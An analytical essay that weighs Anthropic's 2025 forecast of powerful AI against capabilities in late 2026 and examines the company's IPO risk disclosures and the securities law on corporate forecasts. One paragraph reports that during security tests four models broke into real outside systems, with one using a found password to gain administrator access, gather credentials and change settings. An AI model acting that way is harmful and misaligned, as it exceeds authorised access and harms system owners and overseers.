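The period in which Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive has begun and will end in about three months. The table compares Anthropic's four conditions for powerful AI with what AI can now do.

| Condition in the March 2025 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Met in parts of mathematics and computer science, but not shown across most disciplines |
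| Uses any interface that a digital worker uses | Largely met |
| Works by itself for hours, days or weeks | Met for many tasks of several hours and some of several days, but not reliably |
| Controls laboratory equipment and robots | Met in simple forms |

The best evidence for the first condition is that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. But mathematicians can check a proof, and Amodei's doubts are about work that is hard to check. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about fields where researchers must choose a good question or wait for an experiment.

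Anthropic's security tests provide evidence for the second and third conditions. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models broke into real outside systems during these tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed the system's settings. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. However, OpenAI's agents still needed frequent help from researchers on tasks of less than a day, so they could hardly count as working alone for weeks.

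The fourth condition is easy to meet if one demonstration is enough. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University used a system based on GPT-4 to plan reactions and run them on robotic equipment. The condition is much harder to meet if it requires AI to run a varied laboratory with little help.

Anthropic's own judgement also suggests that its forecast has not come true yet. A data centre full of Nobel-level researchers would presumably at least double the pace of AI progress. In documentation dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold in its safety policy for doubling that pace, "though this assessment is uncertain" (reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner, 2026).

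If nothing changes by spring, the forecast will have been too early if read strictly, though defensible if read generously. It will still have been much closer than most forecasts from outside the industry, including the LEAP panel's median of 2050, which was for a somewhat different standard. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model until January, which makes the forecast less likely to come true.

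### What the securities filing says about timing

In June 2026 Anthropic announced in a short notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it "the option to go public". The notice contained no price, number of shares or forecast. Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October.

In the risk factors section of their filings, companies must tell investors what could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section ran to 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic also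 disclosed that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

None of the risk factors quoted in the press gives a year for powerful AI. Anthropic wrote that models may improve "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the company added that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards. Ortutay set the general warning beside Amodei's September forecast about a swarm of AI agents. Amodei had publicly given a range of dates six weeks before the company described the risk to investors.

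Two amendments in November came closer to a forecast. In the first, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for doubled progress. In the second, on 10 November, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the documentation for Mythos 5.2, because the documentation concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic's strongest statement to investors about timing therefore rests on a prediction, and it still gives no date for powerful AI.

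Critics found the filing too mild. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He noted that Anthropic presented self-improving AI as central to its business and expected to lose to competitors without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Five weeks later it did slow down alone, so a prospectus can be a poor guide to what a company will do even in the near future.

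Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. Risk factors exist to inform people who might buy shares, so the complaint is largely about the law. Someone deciding whether to retrain for another career has as much interest in Anthropic's timeline as a shareholder does, but has no right to a prospectus about it.

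### What the law lets a company predict

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue if the registration statement was false or misleading about something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An executive who gives a wrong date on a podcast faces much less legal risk.

Under a 1995 US law, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. The law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on this protection in its prospectus.

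In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If a company tells investors that it expects AGI by early 2027, but an internal survey shows that most of its researchers expect 2029, a buyer could argue that the company should have disclosed the survey, even if the directors sincerely disagree with the researchers. A company whose staff disagree widely about timelines can avoid that argument by giving no date.

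Other rules restrict what a company may publish before an offering, because it could use publicity to increase demand for its shares. This is why the June notice was short. A private company may keep publishing ordinary factual information about its business, but the rule that allows this does not cover forecasts. Amodei still published his September warning while the draft was under review. An essay asking the industry to slow down looks less like an attempt to sell shares than a revenue forecast does, although nothing public shows how Anthropic's lawyers saw it.

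Even a filing without dates carries some risk. Before the offering, The State of AI argued that if Anthropic described the dangers as its own staff do, it would supply evidence to anyone who later sued. If it understated them, earlier public statements by employees such as Hubinger would contradict it. Anthropic's long but undated risk factors look like a compromise between the two.

### The charge that early dates are marketing

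Sceptics argue that AI companies predict powerful AI soon because such predictions are good for business. An early date helps a company raise money because it suggests that today's product will soon become far more valuable. It can also attract researchers who want to be present for the decisive years, and it can persuade a government to act on the company's advice. Even a warning of catastrophe advertises how powerful the product may become. Anthropic could benefit in each of these ways, so its official date is not disinterested evidence.

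A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that a company exaggerated. Amodei told Patel that in 2017, several years before Anthropic existed, he had written down his central idea, that more compute and data would matter far more than clever new methods. In 2019, when he first saw language models improve in this way, he gave the idea about a 50% chance of being right. His confidence grew as the models improved, as a sincere forecaster's would, though this is his own account.

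The charge fits *AI 2027* less well, since its authors don't sell AI. Attention may have helped their group, but Kokotajlo also seems to have planned his life around his forecast. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because he saw a 50% chance of AGI by then. The group has since published later dates, even though newspapers used them to suggest it had been wrong.

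Anthropic gave its earliest date to a government from which it wanted action, and avoided dates with investors who could sue. Its statements might differ in this way because it chose its dates for effect, or because it sincerely held the early forecast and followed its lawyers' advice.

Defenders of early forecasts reply that silence would mislead people too. If a company's leaders expect AI to match Nobel Prize winners within two years, they will buy compute and hire staff accordingly. If they don't share that expectation, students choosing a career and governments planning for unemployment will have to decide without knowing about it. This is a strong reason for a company to publish what it believes, and a stronger one for Anthropic, which as a public benefit corporation must consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders.

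But the reply justifies publishing the whole forecast, not only its most striking date. Readers of the March 2025 submission couldn't tell whether Anthropic put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 55% or 95%, or how widely its leaders disagreed. By contrast, the AI Futures Project publishes each author's median and the reasons for most changes, so outsiders can see who was wrong and by how much. Anthropic could publish the dates by which its leaders see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each ability on its list. Now that its shares are trading, the 1995 protection would generally cover such a forecast if the company added proper warnings.
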